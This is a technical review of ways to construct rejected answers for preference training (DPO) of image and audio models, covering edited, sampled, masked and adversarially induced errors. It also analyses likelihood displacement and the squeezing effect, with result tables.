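Fine-tuning on the chosen answers made every model worse, so the gains from DPO did not come from extra training on good answers. Wadhawan and colleagues attribute them to the contrast between the chosen and rejected answers in each pair. The Qwen models may have had large losses because the chosen answers come from the training data of an older, weaker model, but DPO on the same answers caused no such losses.

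About half of the LLaVA-1.5 model's gain comes from one benchmark, in which GPT-4 grades open-ended answers. The counting part of CV-Bench, a test of visual skills, is a more direct check because counting is the largest category in the training data. Five of the team's six models improved on it by 0.1 to 2.9 points, and the other lost 0.4. The edits seem to teach only a little counting.

The trained models also answered "yes" less often. On NaturalBench, which pairs similar images that call for different answers, they favoured "no" over "yes", most clearly in the case of the larger LLaVA model. Training may have replaced the old bias with a new one, though the models' overall scores on the test rose.

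The team repeated the edits with Qwen3-32B, an open model, and reported 99% of the performance obtained with GPT-4o. The models scored nearly as well before training, so this figure is less impressive than it sounds. LLaVA-1.5 averaged 43.8 before training, 45.0 with the open editor and 45.5 with GPT-4o, so the open editor delivered about 70% of the improvement. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, the three averages were 61.4, 61.3 and 61.5, a change of only 0.1 points with either editor.

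The open editor's set was also smaller, with 8,000 pairs instead of 10,000, because Wadhawan and colleagues left out captions and abstract reasoning, where Qwen3-32B had trouble keeping its edits consistent. In one case, it changed a bathroom into a kitchen but left the bathtub in place, while GPT-4o also replaced the bathtub with an oven.

### Error lists for longer reasoning

The words in a reasoning trace depend on one another, so a single early edit can make the rest incoherent. Developers of multi-step image models have therefore tended to specify the kind of flaw they want instead of the words to change.

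Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *SaFeR-ToolKit*, train models to decide whether a request about an image is safe to answer. The model writes a series of named steps, which they call virtual tools, although no outside software runs. One step might read the text in the image, another might judge what the user intends, and a third might choose between answering and refusing. Gemini 3.0 Pro writes the chosen traces. The rejected ones have one of five flaws:

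- The trace omits a step that the task needs.
- The trace includes a step that doesn't suit the task.
- A step does something other than what its name suggests.
- A step contains invented or false information about the image or context.
- Consecutive steps contradict each other or do not connect.

Only the false-information flaw directly concerns what the model sees in the image. The others concern the choice and order of steps, which suits a safety task but would teach an ordinary image model little about interpreting what it sees.

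Xu and colleagues made the first 3,000 flawed traces by giving Gemini a chosen trace and one of the five flaws, picked at random with equal probability. They used these traces to fine-tune a small image model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, to write its own flawed traces, and did not train the final model on them. The fine-tuned Qwen model then wrote the rejected trace in each of 18,654 pairs.

This is an easy way to produce more examples, but it gives up much of the control. The small model receives only the image and the request, not the chosen trace, so the two traces can differ throughout. It isn't assigned a flaw either, so the five flaws may no longer be balanced. It might also write a sound trace, and Xu and colleagues describe no check for that. The chosen and rejected traces come from different sources, so a model can learn to tell them apart by style.

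The models still improved. GPT-5-mini judged their answers on five safety benchmarks, and the table shows the average percentage that received top marks.

| Model size and measure | SFT | SFT, DPO | SFT, GRPO | SFT, DPO, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, safety | 65.9 | 70.8 | 81.7 | 84.4 |
| 3B, helpfulness | 50.4 | 58.0 | 65.6 | 71.1 |
| 3B, reasoning | 58.0 | 64.6 | 76.5 | 78.9 |
| 7B, safety | 73.2 | 77.0 | 84.4 | 86.3 |
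| 7B, helpfulness | 61.6 | 73.2 | 76.1 | 80.8 |
| 7B, reasoning | 66.8 | 77.9 | 81.5 | 85.3 |

DPO helped on every measure, both alone and before GRPO, though GRPO helped more. The DPO stage also added three times as many good traces as the 6,000 used for SFT. No model was fine-tuned on those extra traces for comparison, so it is uncertain whether the flaws helped. The results also don't show which of the five flaws mattered.

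Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models*, prompt for a style of reasoning instead of giving the model a list. Their task is to find an object part that could serve an unusual purpose, such as the serrated edge of a key for cutting packing tape. The model being trained inspects objects and their parts one at a time before it answers. At each turn, GPT-5.4 writes three responses. It writes the chosen one using a database of what each part can do. The other two are candidates for the rejected response. GPT-5.4 writes one without the database and the other when steered towards fluent but unsupported claims.

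The steering instructions tell GPT-5.4 to overstate weak cues, assume hidden properties and play down the most suitable objects. Qian and colleagues say the steered response receives no grounding information from the database, but their printed prompt includes a verdict on each part and the correct final answer so that GPT-5.4 can avoid them. They call the result a "hard negative", but it differs from the chosen response by far more than a one-word edit. The chosen response must cover every object and explain its solution in detail, while the steered one should skip some objects and keep its solution vague, so a model can tell them apart by thoroughness alone.

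The table shows how often the trained models found both the right object and the right part in 333 test tasks, and how many turns they took on average.

| Training | 4B correct (%) | 4B turns | 8B correct (%) | 8B turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6 | 18.9 | 19.2 | 13.5 |
| SFT | 20.4 | 17.9 | 27.3 | 15.6 |
| DPO, unsteered | 20.1 | 31.7 | 25.8 | 18.5 |
| DPO, steered | 24.0 | 12.8 | 26.1 | 9.1 |
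| SFT, then DPO, steered | 41.7 | 6.2 | 39.3 | 8.1 |

Qian and colleagues credit the steered responses with teaching the model to distrust misleading evidence. SFT followed by DPO on steered responses did far better than any other training, but they did not try the same combination with unsteered responses, so the steering may not be the reason. When the two kinds of response were compared directly, the smaller model solved 13 more tasks with steered responses and the larger model solved one more. Steering had a clearer effect on search length, as searches became shorter with steered responses and longer with unsteered ones.

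### What each instruction leaves to the writing model

These recipes differ mainly in how many decisions the developer makes in advance.

| Recipe | Fixed in advance | Left to the writing model |
|---|---|---|
| Free rewriting, as by Kim and colleagues for audio | Approximate length, a valid wrong option | The kind of mistake, its place and the whole argument |
| Inserted mistakes, Zhou, Cui and colleagues | Broad kinds of mistake | How many mistakes, and how much text changes |
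| Word-level editing, Wadhawan and colleagues | The kind of detail to change | The new value, and any other words that must change with it |
| Five flaws, Xu and colleagues | The flaw, for the first 3,000 traces only | Its place and wording, and later the flaw itself |
| Steering, Qian and colleagues | An answer to avoid and a loose manner of reasoning | The false evidence |

Word-level editing gives the developer the most control over what the pair teaches, but it works best when a few words determine whether the answer is correct. In one VaPR example, the original answer describes a toilet outdoors among grass and trees. To move it indoors, the editor has to add tiled walls, a sink and the corner of a bathroom, leaving little of the original answer. Wadhawan and colleagues found that captions and abstract reasoning contributed little to training, and suggest breaking such tasks into simpler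 questions about single details.

The toilet example is also useful because a model can learn to prefer the correct answer only by looking at the picture. Without looking, it would guess that a toilet is in a bathroom. In the turquoise living room example, a guess would favour the correct answer. VaPR's instructions ask for realistic changes, but not for the change that a careless model would expect. POVID did aim for this with its fishing poles, but let GPT-4V rewrite the surrounding text. An editor could easily combine the two ideas by replacing a single object with one that usually appears in such a scene.

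Wadhawan and colleagues compared the two methods by training models on 10,000 of their own VaPR pairs and on POVID's 17,000. Across ten benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 rose from an average of 43.8 to 45.5 with VaPR and 44.2 with POVID. Qwen2-VL went from 62.9 to 63.7 with VaPR and 62.7 with POVID. These results favour word-level editing, but the questions and chosen answers also differed, and the benchmarks did not include the caption test on which POVID had done best.

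The closest equivalent to a word-level edit for longer traces is Xu and colleagues' set of 3,000 seeds, in which Gemini added a known flaw to an existing trace. In the 18,654 pairs they trained on, the two traces no longer match that closely. Cost may not be a strong reason to give up the close match, since GPT-4o's edits for VaPR cost about $300, or a cent per pair, though longer traces would cost more.

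## Rejected answers taken from the model itself or from damaged inputs

Developers can ask a model for an error (a prompted negative) or use one it makes without being asked (a sampled negative). They can also induce errors by hiding or distorting part of the input. The procedures described here come from work on image models.

### Errors found by testing the model

*LongPerceptualThoughts* (Liao, Elflein and colleagues, 2025) started from 500 images with detailed descriptions written by people. GPT-4o-mini turned the descriptions into 4,590 multiple-choice questions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model to be trained, then answered each question from the image, writing a short reasoning trace before picking an option. A program can check that option against the answer key, so nobody has to judge the trace.

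Another model, the text-only reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, then extended the short traces. It received the description, the question and the short trace, followed by a word such as "Wait" or "Hmm", and continued from there to its own answer. Because it was reading a description, it sometimes wrote phrases like "As the description says", and Liao and colleagues discarded traces containing them. They combined the rest into 17,208 pairs of three kinds.

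| Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|
| A short trace with the right answer | A short trace with a wrong answer |
| A mistaken short trace, extended to the right answer | The same short trace with its wrong answer |
| A short trace with the right answer | The same trace, extended, with the right answer |

When both traces are short, both come from the same model, so DPO cannot learn a difference in authorship. When the chosen trace extends a mistaken one, the two share the same opening, and the gradients for the shared words cancel. DPO then raises the probability of the correction and lowers that of the wrong final answer, but does not make the original misperception less likely. When both answers are right, the rejected text contains no known error. Liao and colleagues added these pairs to favour compact reasoning, and the model's responses became shorter after DPO.

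Average accuracy on five visual tests was 58.5% before training, 59.9% after SFT and 61.9% after DPO. The largest gain was on V\*, a test of finding small details, where accuracy rose from 48.5% to 60.3%, but SFT alone had produced that gain. The size of the gain also depends on how the test is run. In *Long Grounded Thoughts*, Acuna, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the same starting model at 75.4% on V\* and a model trained on the LongPerceptualThoughts data at 80.6%.

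Acuna and colleagues used the same pairing rules on a much larger collection of over a million questions. When the writing model had only descriptions to work from, its questions became repetitive because it kept writing about the most prominent objects, so they also gave it the names and positions of objects that a detector had found. To make questions harder, they had a language model merge several questions about the same image into one that required intermediate steps.

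Questions need to be hard enough that the model sometimes gets them wrong, or sampling yields no rejected answers. Qwen2.5-VL answered 36.7% of the LongPerceptualThoughts questions correctly in all eight attempts, but only 3.3% of the merged questions. DPO after SFT still added only about 0.6 points on average across five tests.

Acuna and colleagues use the answer key to check only the final option. They state that they do not verify the trace itself and infer its correctness from the answer, which they consider a reasonable approximation at scale. But a trace can describe the image perfectly and end with the wrong letter, or misdescribe it and end with the right one. In one of their examples, the question is whether a wristband is on the left or right side of a dog. Their trained model first states that there is no dog, then notes that the question mentions one, claims to find it and picks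 the correct side. They present this as self-correction, but with two options a guess would be right half the time, and the trace would be marked correct either way.

Wang, Chen and colleagues had already collected sampled negatives on a larger scale in *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024). They had InternVL2 models answer each question several times, and obtained about 2.5 million pairs from questions with known answers. They also rejected responses that never gave a clear final answer, a fault of form unrelated to the image. They credit this rule with part of a rise from 52.3 to 56.4 on IFEval, a text test of instruction following.

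Wang and colleagues left out datasets whose answer keys are single words or short phrases, because a program might mark a correct answer wrong if it used a synonym or a full sentence. Multiple-choice keys can also be doubtful. One of their questions asks why somebody would own a teddy bear, coloured pencils and a patterned blanket. According to the key, the bear was a gift and the owner is a fan of art. Another option, that the owner is a child who likes teddy bears and drawing, seems at least as likely, but a response that chose it would be used as a rejected answer.

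A developer who samples rejected answers from the model can't control which mistakes they contain, even when choosing the questions. Counting questions will produce wrong counts, but also misread options and faulty reasoning. The supply of these rejected answers is also limited, as Kim and colleagues found with audio.

### Errors induced by damaging the input

For questions without a checkable answer, Wang and colleagues used a method they call Dropout Next-Token Prediction. An InternVL2 model answers a question $x$ about an image, and its whole response $y$ becomes the chosen answer. A program then deletes the second half, from token $j$ onwards, and the model writes a new ending without the image:

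$$\tilde y_{\geq j} \sim M_0(\,\cdot \mid x,\, y_{<j}).$$

Here $M_0$ is the model and $y_{<j}$ is the half that remains. The rejected answer is that half plus the new ending. Wang and colleagues don't instruct the model to make mistakes. They assume that an ending written without the image will contain more false statements than one written with it, and they produced about 750,000 pairs on that basis.

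The assumption can hold on average but fail for a particular pair. In one printed example, the question is where a woman is, and the chosen answer is a public park. The half of that answer that was kept mentions grass, trees, benches and people. The blind ending repeats the bench and the people and reaches the same conclusion. Its reasoning is weaker than the original's, and it includes an odd remark about benches in libraries, but a reader would struggle to find a false statement about the image.

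The method uses about 571 tokens per pair, compared with about 993 for RLAIF-V, an existing method that splits each answer into separate claims and checks them. When paired with the same chosen answers, the two kinds of rejected answer reduced hallucination by similar amounts.

In *Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models via Noise-Aware Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) start with questions and existing preference pairs from the RLAIF-V dataset. They have LLaVA-1.5 answer each question twice more, once with the image completely masked and once with the question completely masked. In their example, the image shows a polar bear and the question is whether the bear is white. The model answers that the bear is brown when it can't see the image, and describes a white polar bear in profile when it can't see the question.

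Only the answer given without the image is wrong. The description is true and even includes the requested colour, but it ignores the question. It might have been a good answer to "Describe the image". A model that guesses "brown" without seeing the image will also be right whenever the picture shows a brown bear.

Zhang and colleagues don't filter out such cases. They change the loss so that doubtful pairs have less influence:

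$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NaPO}} = \frac{1}{q}\big(1 - \sigma(m)^q\big), \qquad 0 < q \leq 1.$$

Here $m$ is the DPO margin. As $q$ approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary DPO loss. When $q$ is above zero, the weight on each pair is the DPO weight multiplied by $\sigma(m)^q$, which is small when the margin is strongly negative. For a margin of −4, the DPO weight is 0.98, but with $q = 0.5$ it falls to 0.13. A pair that the model persistently ranks against its label therefore has little effect, on the theory that the label may be wrong. During training, $q$ changes with the average margin of each batch.

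On the part of VLind-Bench that measures reliance on language habits, where a higher score means less reliance, LLaVA-1.5 scored 25.4 after DPO on the original RLAIF-V pairs. Adding the masked answers raised the score to 32.2 with the ordinary DPO loss and to 44.0 with the modified loss. A drawback of the modified loss is that it also gives less weight to genuine errors that are hard to train out of the model.

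Distorting an image changes the input less than removing it, but the resulting rejected answers can be less useful. Wang and colleagues found that answers to corrupted images were much worse than answers given with no image, and suggest that this is because models see plenty of plain text in training but few corrupted images. In *Modality-Balancing Preference Optimization of Large Multimodal Models by Adversarial Negative Mining*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) give the example of Qwen2-VL, which replied only that there was a castle when asked which historical landmarks were visible in a picture with random noise.

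Liu and colleagues alter the image deliberately instead, in a method called MBPO. They first look for chosen answers that depend on the picture, using a measure called image information gain:

$$\text{IIG} = \ln p_\theta(y_w \mid q, I) - \ln p_\theta(y_w \mid q, I_b).$$

In this formula, $q$ is the question, $y_w$ the chosen answer, $I$ the image and $I_b$ a blank image of the same size. A value of 3 means that the picture makes the answer about 20 times more probable. They take 10,000 examples with high values and change each image in 20 small steps:

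$$I^{(t+1)} = \Pi\Big(I^{(t)} + \alpha\, \operatorname{sign}\big(-\nabla_{I} \ln p_\theta(y_w \mid q, I^{(t)})\big)\Big).$$

The gradient gives the direction in which changing each pixel value makes the chosen answer less probable. The program moves the value in that direction by $\alpha$, about four levels on the usual 0 to 255 scale, and $\Pi$ keeps it within a fixed distance of the original. The model then answers the question from the altered image, and that answer becomes the rejected one. For the landmarks picture, Qwen2-VL now named the Colosseum and the Pantheon. This mistake is more useful because it answers the question and is what a model might say from general knowledge of famous landmarks.

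Liu and colleagues describe the rejected answers as incorrect yet highly probable, but the procedure doesn't check that they are incorrect. The attack lowers the probability of one wording. If the chosen answer were "The dog is asleep on the sofa", the model could still respond with "A dog is sleeping on a couch", and training on the pair would penalise a correct paraphrase.

After collecting the pairs, they train with a form of GRPO that gives every chosen answer a reward of 2 and every rejected answer 0. Because each group has only two answers, these rewards always become scores of +1 and −1, whether the rejected answer is badly wrong or right. Training on the altered-image pairs alone reduced the share of Qwen2.5-VL's captions with an invented object from 14.1% to 7.5%. Training on pairs made with random noise reduced it only to 12.4%.

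All three methods use the damage only to produce the rejected text. During training, the model sees the intact question and image with both answers. POVID, by contrast, uses the noised image in its loss.

### Borderline cases

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations*, have the model add false statements to its own answers. Their method, APASI, begins with the model describing thousands of images. Each description becomes a chosen answer, and a program counts which objects the model tends to mention together. The rejected answer is then made as follows:

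1. The program picks about a fifth of the sentences for replacement, with later sentences more likely, because hallucinations tend to come late in a description. In a description of five sentences, the last has a 26% chance of being picked and the first 14%.
2. It chooses an object that often accompanies the others but is missing from this description, such as a chair in a room with a couch.
3. It starts a new sentence with a stock phrase, such as "In the background, a chair can be seen".
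4. The model completes that sentence without the image.

The opening phrase prompts the model in training to add an extra object, and because the image is missing, the model invents the details. The developer can therefore choose the type of error, even though the model writes most of the new sentence.

Both parts were necessary. Before training, LLaVA-1.5 invented an object in 51.0% of its descriptions, and training with APASI reduced this to 38.1%. When Lu and colleagues removed the opening phrase and had the model continue without the image, the rate after training rose to 66.7%. They suggest that the model often failed to hallucinate without the image. A vague but true sentence could even be more accurate than the one it replaced, which would reverse the labels. This is a reason for caution about Dropout Next-Token Prediction, although that method replaces half the answer and worked well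 with a different model.

Replacing only the object's name, without rewriting the rest of the sentence, gave 49.6%, barely better than no training. Lu and colleagues found that such swaps could clash absurdly with the surrounding text. VaPR avoids this by having GPT-4o fit each edit to its sentence.

APASI checks that the new object is absent from the model's description, but the object could still be in the image. If the model overlooked a real chair and APASI added a chair to the rejected answer, that answer would be more complete than the chosen one. Inventing sounds based on captions has the same weakness.

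In *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs*, Nam and Jeong (2026) intervene to improve the answers, then look for errors that remain. LLaVA-1.5 writes eight captions of an image, and an image generator draws a new picture from each. The judge, a larger model called Qwen2.5-VL-72B, compares each new picture with the original and lists what they share. An object invented in a caption may appear in the new picture, but the comparison with the original should keep it off the list. The judge then merges the lists into a single visual cue.

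LLaVA then describes the original image eight times with this cue in its context. The judge picks the description that best matches the image as the chosen answer and the worst match as the rejected one. In one example, both descriptions mention a bicycle, but the rejected one puts it on the wrong side and adds a second bicycle. This mistake counts as found, even though the model had the cue to help it, because it wasn't requested by a prompt or caused by a damaged input. The cue is absent during DPO, so the model has to learn to describe images without it.

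The developer has some influence over which errors enter the data, because the judge is instructed to choose as worst a description that is plausible but probably unsupported rather than one that is merely short or generic. But the judge must always choose a worst description, so if all eight are accurate, an accurate one still becomes the rejected answer. Two other judges agreed with the original selections in 98.4% and 95.8% of cases. This makes the choice look consistent, but models with similar weaknesses could agree on the same mistake.

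### Sources of rejected answers compared

| Source | Who makes the error | What that model sees | Can the developer choose the type? | What checks that it is an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted negative | Usually another model, on request | The correct answer, with a description, the image or neither | Yes, if the prompt is specific | Often nothing beyond a sample checked by people |
| Sampled negative, Liao and colleagues, Acuna and colleagues | The model in training | The image and question | Only through the questions | The answer key, for the final answer only |
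| Image removed halfway, Wang and colleagues | An InternVL2 model | The question and half an answer | No | Nothing |
| One input masked, Zhang and colleagues | The model in training | The question or the image | Only which input it ignores | Nothing, but the loss discounts doubtful pairs |
| Image altered, Liu and colleagues | The model in training | The question and altered image | No | Nothing |
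| Injected sentence, Lu and colleagues | The model in training, from a set opening | The question, earlier text and opening phrase | Yes, an added object | The object's absence from the model's own description |
| Cue, then ranking, Nam and Jeong | The model in training | The image, prompt and visual cue | Partly, through the judge's instructions | A larger image model |

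## How likely the rejected answer is under the model being trained

A common objection to prompted negatives is that the model in training would never have written them. The argument has four steps:

1. DPO lowers the probability of the rejected answer.
2. Lowering the probability of a text corrects no error if the model would never have written that text.
3. Prompted negatives are often texts of this kind, because another model wrote them.
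4. Training on them is therefore wasted, or moves the model in a direction that nobody intended.

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) expect little benefit from data like POVID's, in which GPT-4V adds mistakes to correct answers, because the errors "do not originate from the model itself". Liu and colleagues chose to alter images partly because, they argue, answers rewritten by an outside model are often very different from anything the model being trained would produce.

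### Both answers can become less likely

DPO usually does lower the probability of the rejected answer, but it can lower that of the chosen answer too. The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so these two outcomes have the same loss when β is 0.2:

| Log-ratio, chosen | Log-ratio, rejected | Margin | Loss | Change in chosen probability | Change in rejected probability |
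|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −4 | 1 | 0.313 | × 2.7 | × 0.018 |
| −2 | −7 | 1 | 0.313 | × 0.14 | × 0.0009 |

In the second row, the chosen answer has become seven times less likely, and the probability it lost has gone to answers outside the pair. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. They call it benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the likelihoods of both the chosen and rejected answers also fall on test data.

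Some decline is to be expected. For answers drawn at random from the reference model, the average log-ratio is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) \leq 0,$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are and is never negative. Any change to the model therefore makes its old answers less likely on average. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes an argument of this type, which concludes that DPO inevitably lowers the likelihood of chosen answers. That goes too far, because chosen answers are a selection and not a random sample, and Razin and colleagues found sets of pairs for which their likelihood rose.

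The same team also produced displacement by training three models, each on a single prompt with one-word answers. When "No" was the chosen answer and "Never" the rejected one, OLMo-1B's probability for "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When "Yes" was chosen over "No", Llama-3-8B's probability for "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the gains went to harmless variants such as lowercase "yes".

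The reason lies in how a language model scores words. It turns the text so far into a vector $h$ and scores each word $z$ by the inner product of $h$ with that word's own vector $W_z$. For one-word answers,

$$\ln \pi(y_w \mid x) - \ln \pi(y_l \mid x) = \langle W_{y_w} - W_{y_l},\, h \rangle,$$

so training moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$. Whatever the two answers have in common cancels out of that direction. In an invented example, each word has two coordinates, one for how affirmative it is and one for how plain it is. "No" minus "Never" is then $(1, 1)$, and one step in that direction has these effects:

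| Word | Vector | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | (1, 1) | +2 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| No | (−1, 1) | 0 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Never | (−2, 0) | −2 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

"Never" is more negative than "No", so training a model away from "Never" also moves it towards "Yes". Similarly, if a model represented number words in order of size, training it to prefer "two" to "three" when counting barks might raise the probability of "one".

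For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity that they call the CHES score:

$$\text{CHES} = \Big\langle \sum_k h_{w,k},\ \sum_{k'} h_{l,k'} \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_k h_{w,k} \Big\|^2.$$

Here $h_{w,k}$ and $h_{l,k'}$ are the model's vectors at each position in the chosen and rejected answers. A higher score predicts more displacement. When they trained models on sets of 512 pairs with different scores, the likelihood of the chosen answers fell most in the highest-scoring sets and rose in the lowest-scoring ones. The number of edits between the two answers did not predict displacement. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected answer was often longer than the chosen one, because a longer rejected answer adds more terms to the first sum, nearly all of them positive.

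If the two sums have the same length as vectors, the score can't exceed zero, and it reaches zero when they are identical. A hard negative made by changing one word keeps the sums close together, so it should score near zero. But the experiments used ordinary chat data, in which such edits are rare, and the image models trained on VaPR's edits did improve. The risk of displacement is worth measuring when training on hard negatives, but it isn't yet a reason to avoid them.

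Sampled negatives carry the same risk. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer unsafe requests twice and trained it to prefer refusals. Both answers were refusals for over 70% of the requests, so the pairs were very similar, and the model's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The model was likely to write either answer in each pair. Adding an SFT loss prevented the drop, and keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores worked better still. Kim and colleagues use the first remedy in their audio training, adding an SFT loss with a weight of 1.

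### Pushing down text that is already unlikely

Lowering a text that the model would never write may sound merely useless, but it can do harm. Suppose that training lowers the log-probability of one rejected word $y_l$ by a gradient step of size $\eta$ on the word scores. The score $s_z$ of each word changes by

$$\Delta s_z = \eta\,\big(\pi(z) - \mathbb{1}[z = y_l]\big),$$

where the last term is 1 for the rejected word and 0 for every other word. The rejected word's score falls, and all the others rise in proportion to their current probability. The table shows one step of size 1 for a model that has four possible next words.

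| Word | Before (%) | After rejecting D (%) | After rejecting B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60.0 | 68.0 | 80.8 |
| B | 30.0 | 25.2 | 11.0 |
| C | 9.9 | 6.8 | 8.1 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Rejecting B, a word the model often uses, moves probability mainly from B to A. Rejecting D frees less than a tenth of a percentage point, yet A gains eight points, almost all from B and C. If B were the right answer, the part of the update that rejects D would have made B less likely. The part of DPO that raises the chosen answer counteracts this, but may not be strong enough to prevent the drop.

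Researchers call this the squeezing effect. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) finds that it is strongest when the rejected answer is already improbable, and that it grows during DPO because training makes rejected answers less probable. A sampled negative can therefore become improbable during training, like a prompted one. DPO's weighting only partly protects against this, because each pair's weight starts at 0.5 even when the rejected answer is absurd.

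Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, add a second weight, which multiplies the rejected answer's log-ratio:

$$w = \sigma\left(\frac{\bar\ell(y_l) - \ell_{\text{floor}}}{\tau}\right).$$

Here $\bar\ell(y_l)$ is the average log-probability per token of the rejected answer, and the default settings are $\ell_{\text{floor}} = -3$ and $\tau = 1$. A rejected answer averaging −2 gets a weight of 0.73, and one averaging −6 gets 0.05. They tested the method on image captions with the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, using CIDEr, which measures how closely captions match human-written ones. Ordinary DPO scored 137.2, and their full method, which also changes the SFT stage, scored 142.6.

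Most of that gain does not depend on adjusting the weight for each pair, since a fixed weight still gave 141.5. But without the filter that removes extremely improbable rejected answers, the score dropped to 137.4. This suggests that those answers cause most of the harm and that moderately unlikely ones are fairly safe.

The claim that such text corrects no error also has a weakness. A model stores its habits in shared parameters, so lowering the probability of one sentence also affects similar sentences. An audio model might never write "I can hear what might be three barks", but training against that sentence could also make it less likely to say "three barks" in its own words. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) offers some support. It separates DPO's updates into those that raise the probability of chosen answers and those that lower the probability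 of rejected ones. The raising updates accounted for most of the model's movement towards answers like those in the training data. The lowering updates had their effect later and on less familiar data, where they may help DPO generalize better than SFT.

### How unlikely prompted errors are

Kim and colleagues measured this for audio by calculating the negative log-likelihood (NLL) per token, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model, on 4,000 paired samples. They did this for both the starting Qwen2.5-Omni-7B model and the fine-tuned version that serves as the reference model for DPO.

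| Traces | NLL, starting model | NLL, after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Correct short traces (chosen) | 2.173 | 0.715 |
| Prompted errors (rejected) | 2.510 | 1.948 |
| Sampled errors (rejected) | 0.767 | 1.615 |

An NLL of 2.510 corresponds to a typical probability of about 8% for each token, and 0.767 to about 46%. Before fine-tuning, the prompted errors were much less likely than the model's own errors. But the correct traces were nearly as unlikely as the prompted errors, so the low probability probably came mostly from the style of the dataset rather than from the mistakes.

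Fine-tuning taught the model that style. The prompted errors resemble the correct traces in length and format, so their probability rose to about 14% per token. The probability of the sampled errors fell to about 20%, because they reflect how the model wrote before fine-tuning. The gap between the two shrank from 1.743 to 0.333. Under the default weighting of Zhang, Cai and colleagues, prompted errors would have a weight of about 0.74 and sampled ones 0.80, so neither would count as extremely improbable. However, those defaults were chosen for image captions.

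The remaining gap is larger than it looks, because log-probabilities add up over a text. Over 100 tokens, a difference of 0.333 per token makes the sampled text about 300 trillion times more probable. Even so, every particular text of that length is improbable, including those the model generates itself. An average also doesn't show which tokens are improbable. A trace may be improbable under the model because of an unusual adjective, even if it contains a mishearing that the model often makes.

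Prompted errors were also easier to distinguish from the chosen answers. For pairs of a correct short trace and a wrong one, the rejected trace's NLL exceeded the chosen trace's by 1.233 when the error was prompted and by 0.900 when it was sampled. In theory, the greater difference between the answers could reduce displacement, but the rejected answer's lower likelihood could increase squeezing. A rejected answer that is both probable and clearly different from the chosen one would avoid both problems.

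### Prompted against sampled errors

Kim and colleagues also trained models on each kind of error. Sampling gave them far less data than prompting, because it produces a usable trace only when the model answers wrongly and also writes out some reasoning. One sampling run over 50,000 questions produced 4,100 usable traces, compared with 31,400 from prompting. A second sampling run added 4,300, but 1,800 of those were for questions the first run had already covered.

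This shortage may matter less for DPO than it seems. Kim and colleagues used 60,000 pairs in their final DPO stage, 20,000 of each of three types, and had 654,000 questions available. At the same 8% yield, one sampling run over all the questions would produce about 54,000 traces. The errors would still be limited to the kinds this one model makes, which Kim and colleagues consider a disadvantage if other models are to use the data.

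The table shows the accuracy of the trained models. In the small fine-tuning test, the model imitated traces from 50,000 questions, including traces that start with an error and then correct it. In the DPO test, which came after full fine-tuning, the errors served as rejected answers.

| Training | MMAU test-mini | MMAR | MMSU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small SFT, sampled errors | 72.9 | 58.3 | 64.4 |
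| Small SFT, prompted errors | 74.6 | 60.2 | 63.3 |
| Full SFT, no DPO | 76.3 | 62.2 | 65.0 |
| Full SFT, then DPO, sampled errors | 77.9 | 63.7 | 65.8 |
| Full SFT, then DPO, prompted errors | 78.2 | 63.7 | 66.0 |

After DPO, the model trained on prompted errors answered 3 more questions correctly than the other model out of 1,000 on MMAU and about 10 more out of 5,000 on MMSU, and the two models tied on MMAR. These differences are too small to rank the methods. If the two models differed in correctness on just 50 of the MMAU questions, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about seven. Each score also comes from a single training run, and the scores from Nam's repeated runs on another audio model differed by more than these gaps.

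Kim and colleagues conclude that prompted errors "generally outperform" sampled ones. The small fine-tuning test gives that more support, with prompted errors ahead by 17 questions on MMAU and 19 on MMAR. But sampled errors were ahead by about 55 questions on MMSU, the speech test. The experiment is also weak evidence about rejected answers, because the model was trained to imitate the errors.

For DPO, it is fairer to conclude that prompted errors did no worse than sampled ones. This is still evidence against the objection, because prompted errors should do clearly worse if the objection is right. The evidence is limited because the sampled errors came from the model before fine-tuning. Their NLL had doubled by the time DPO began, so they no longer represented the mistakes the model was most likely to make. Sampling new errors from the fine-tuned model would be a stronger test. The DPO runs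 also differed in some of their chosen answers, because one type of chosen trace begins with an error from the same source as the rejected answers and then corrects it.

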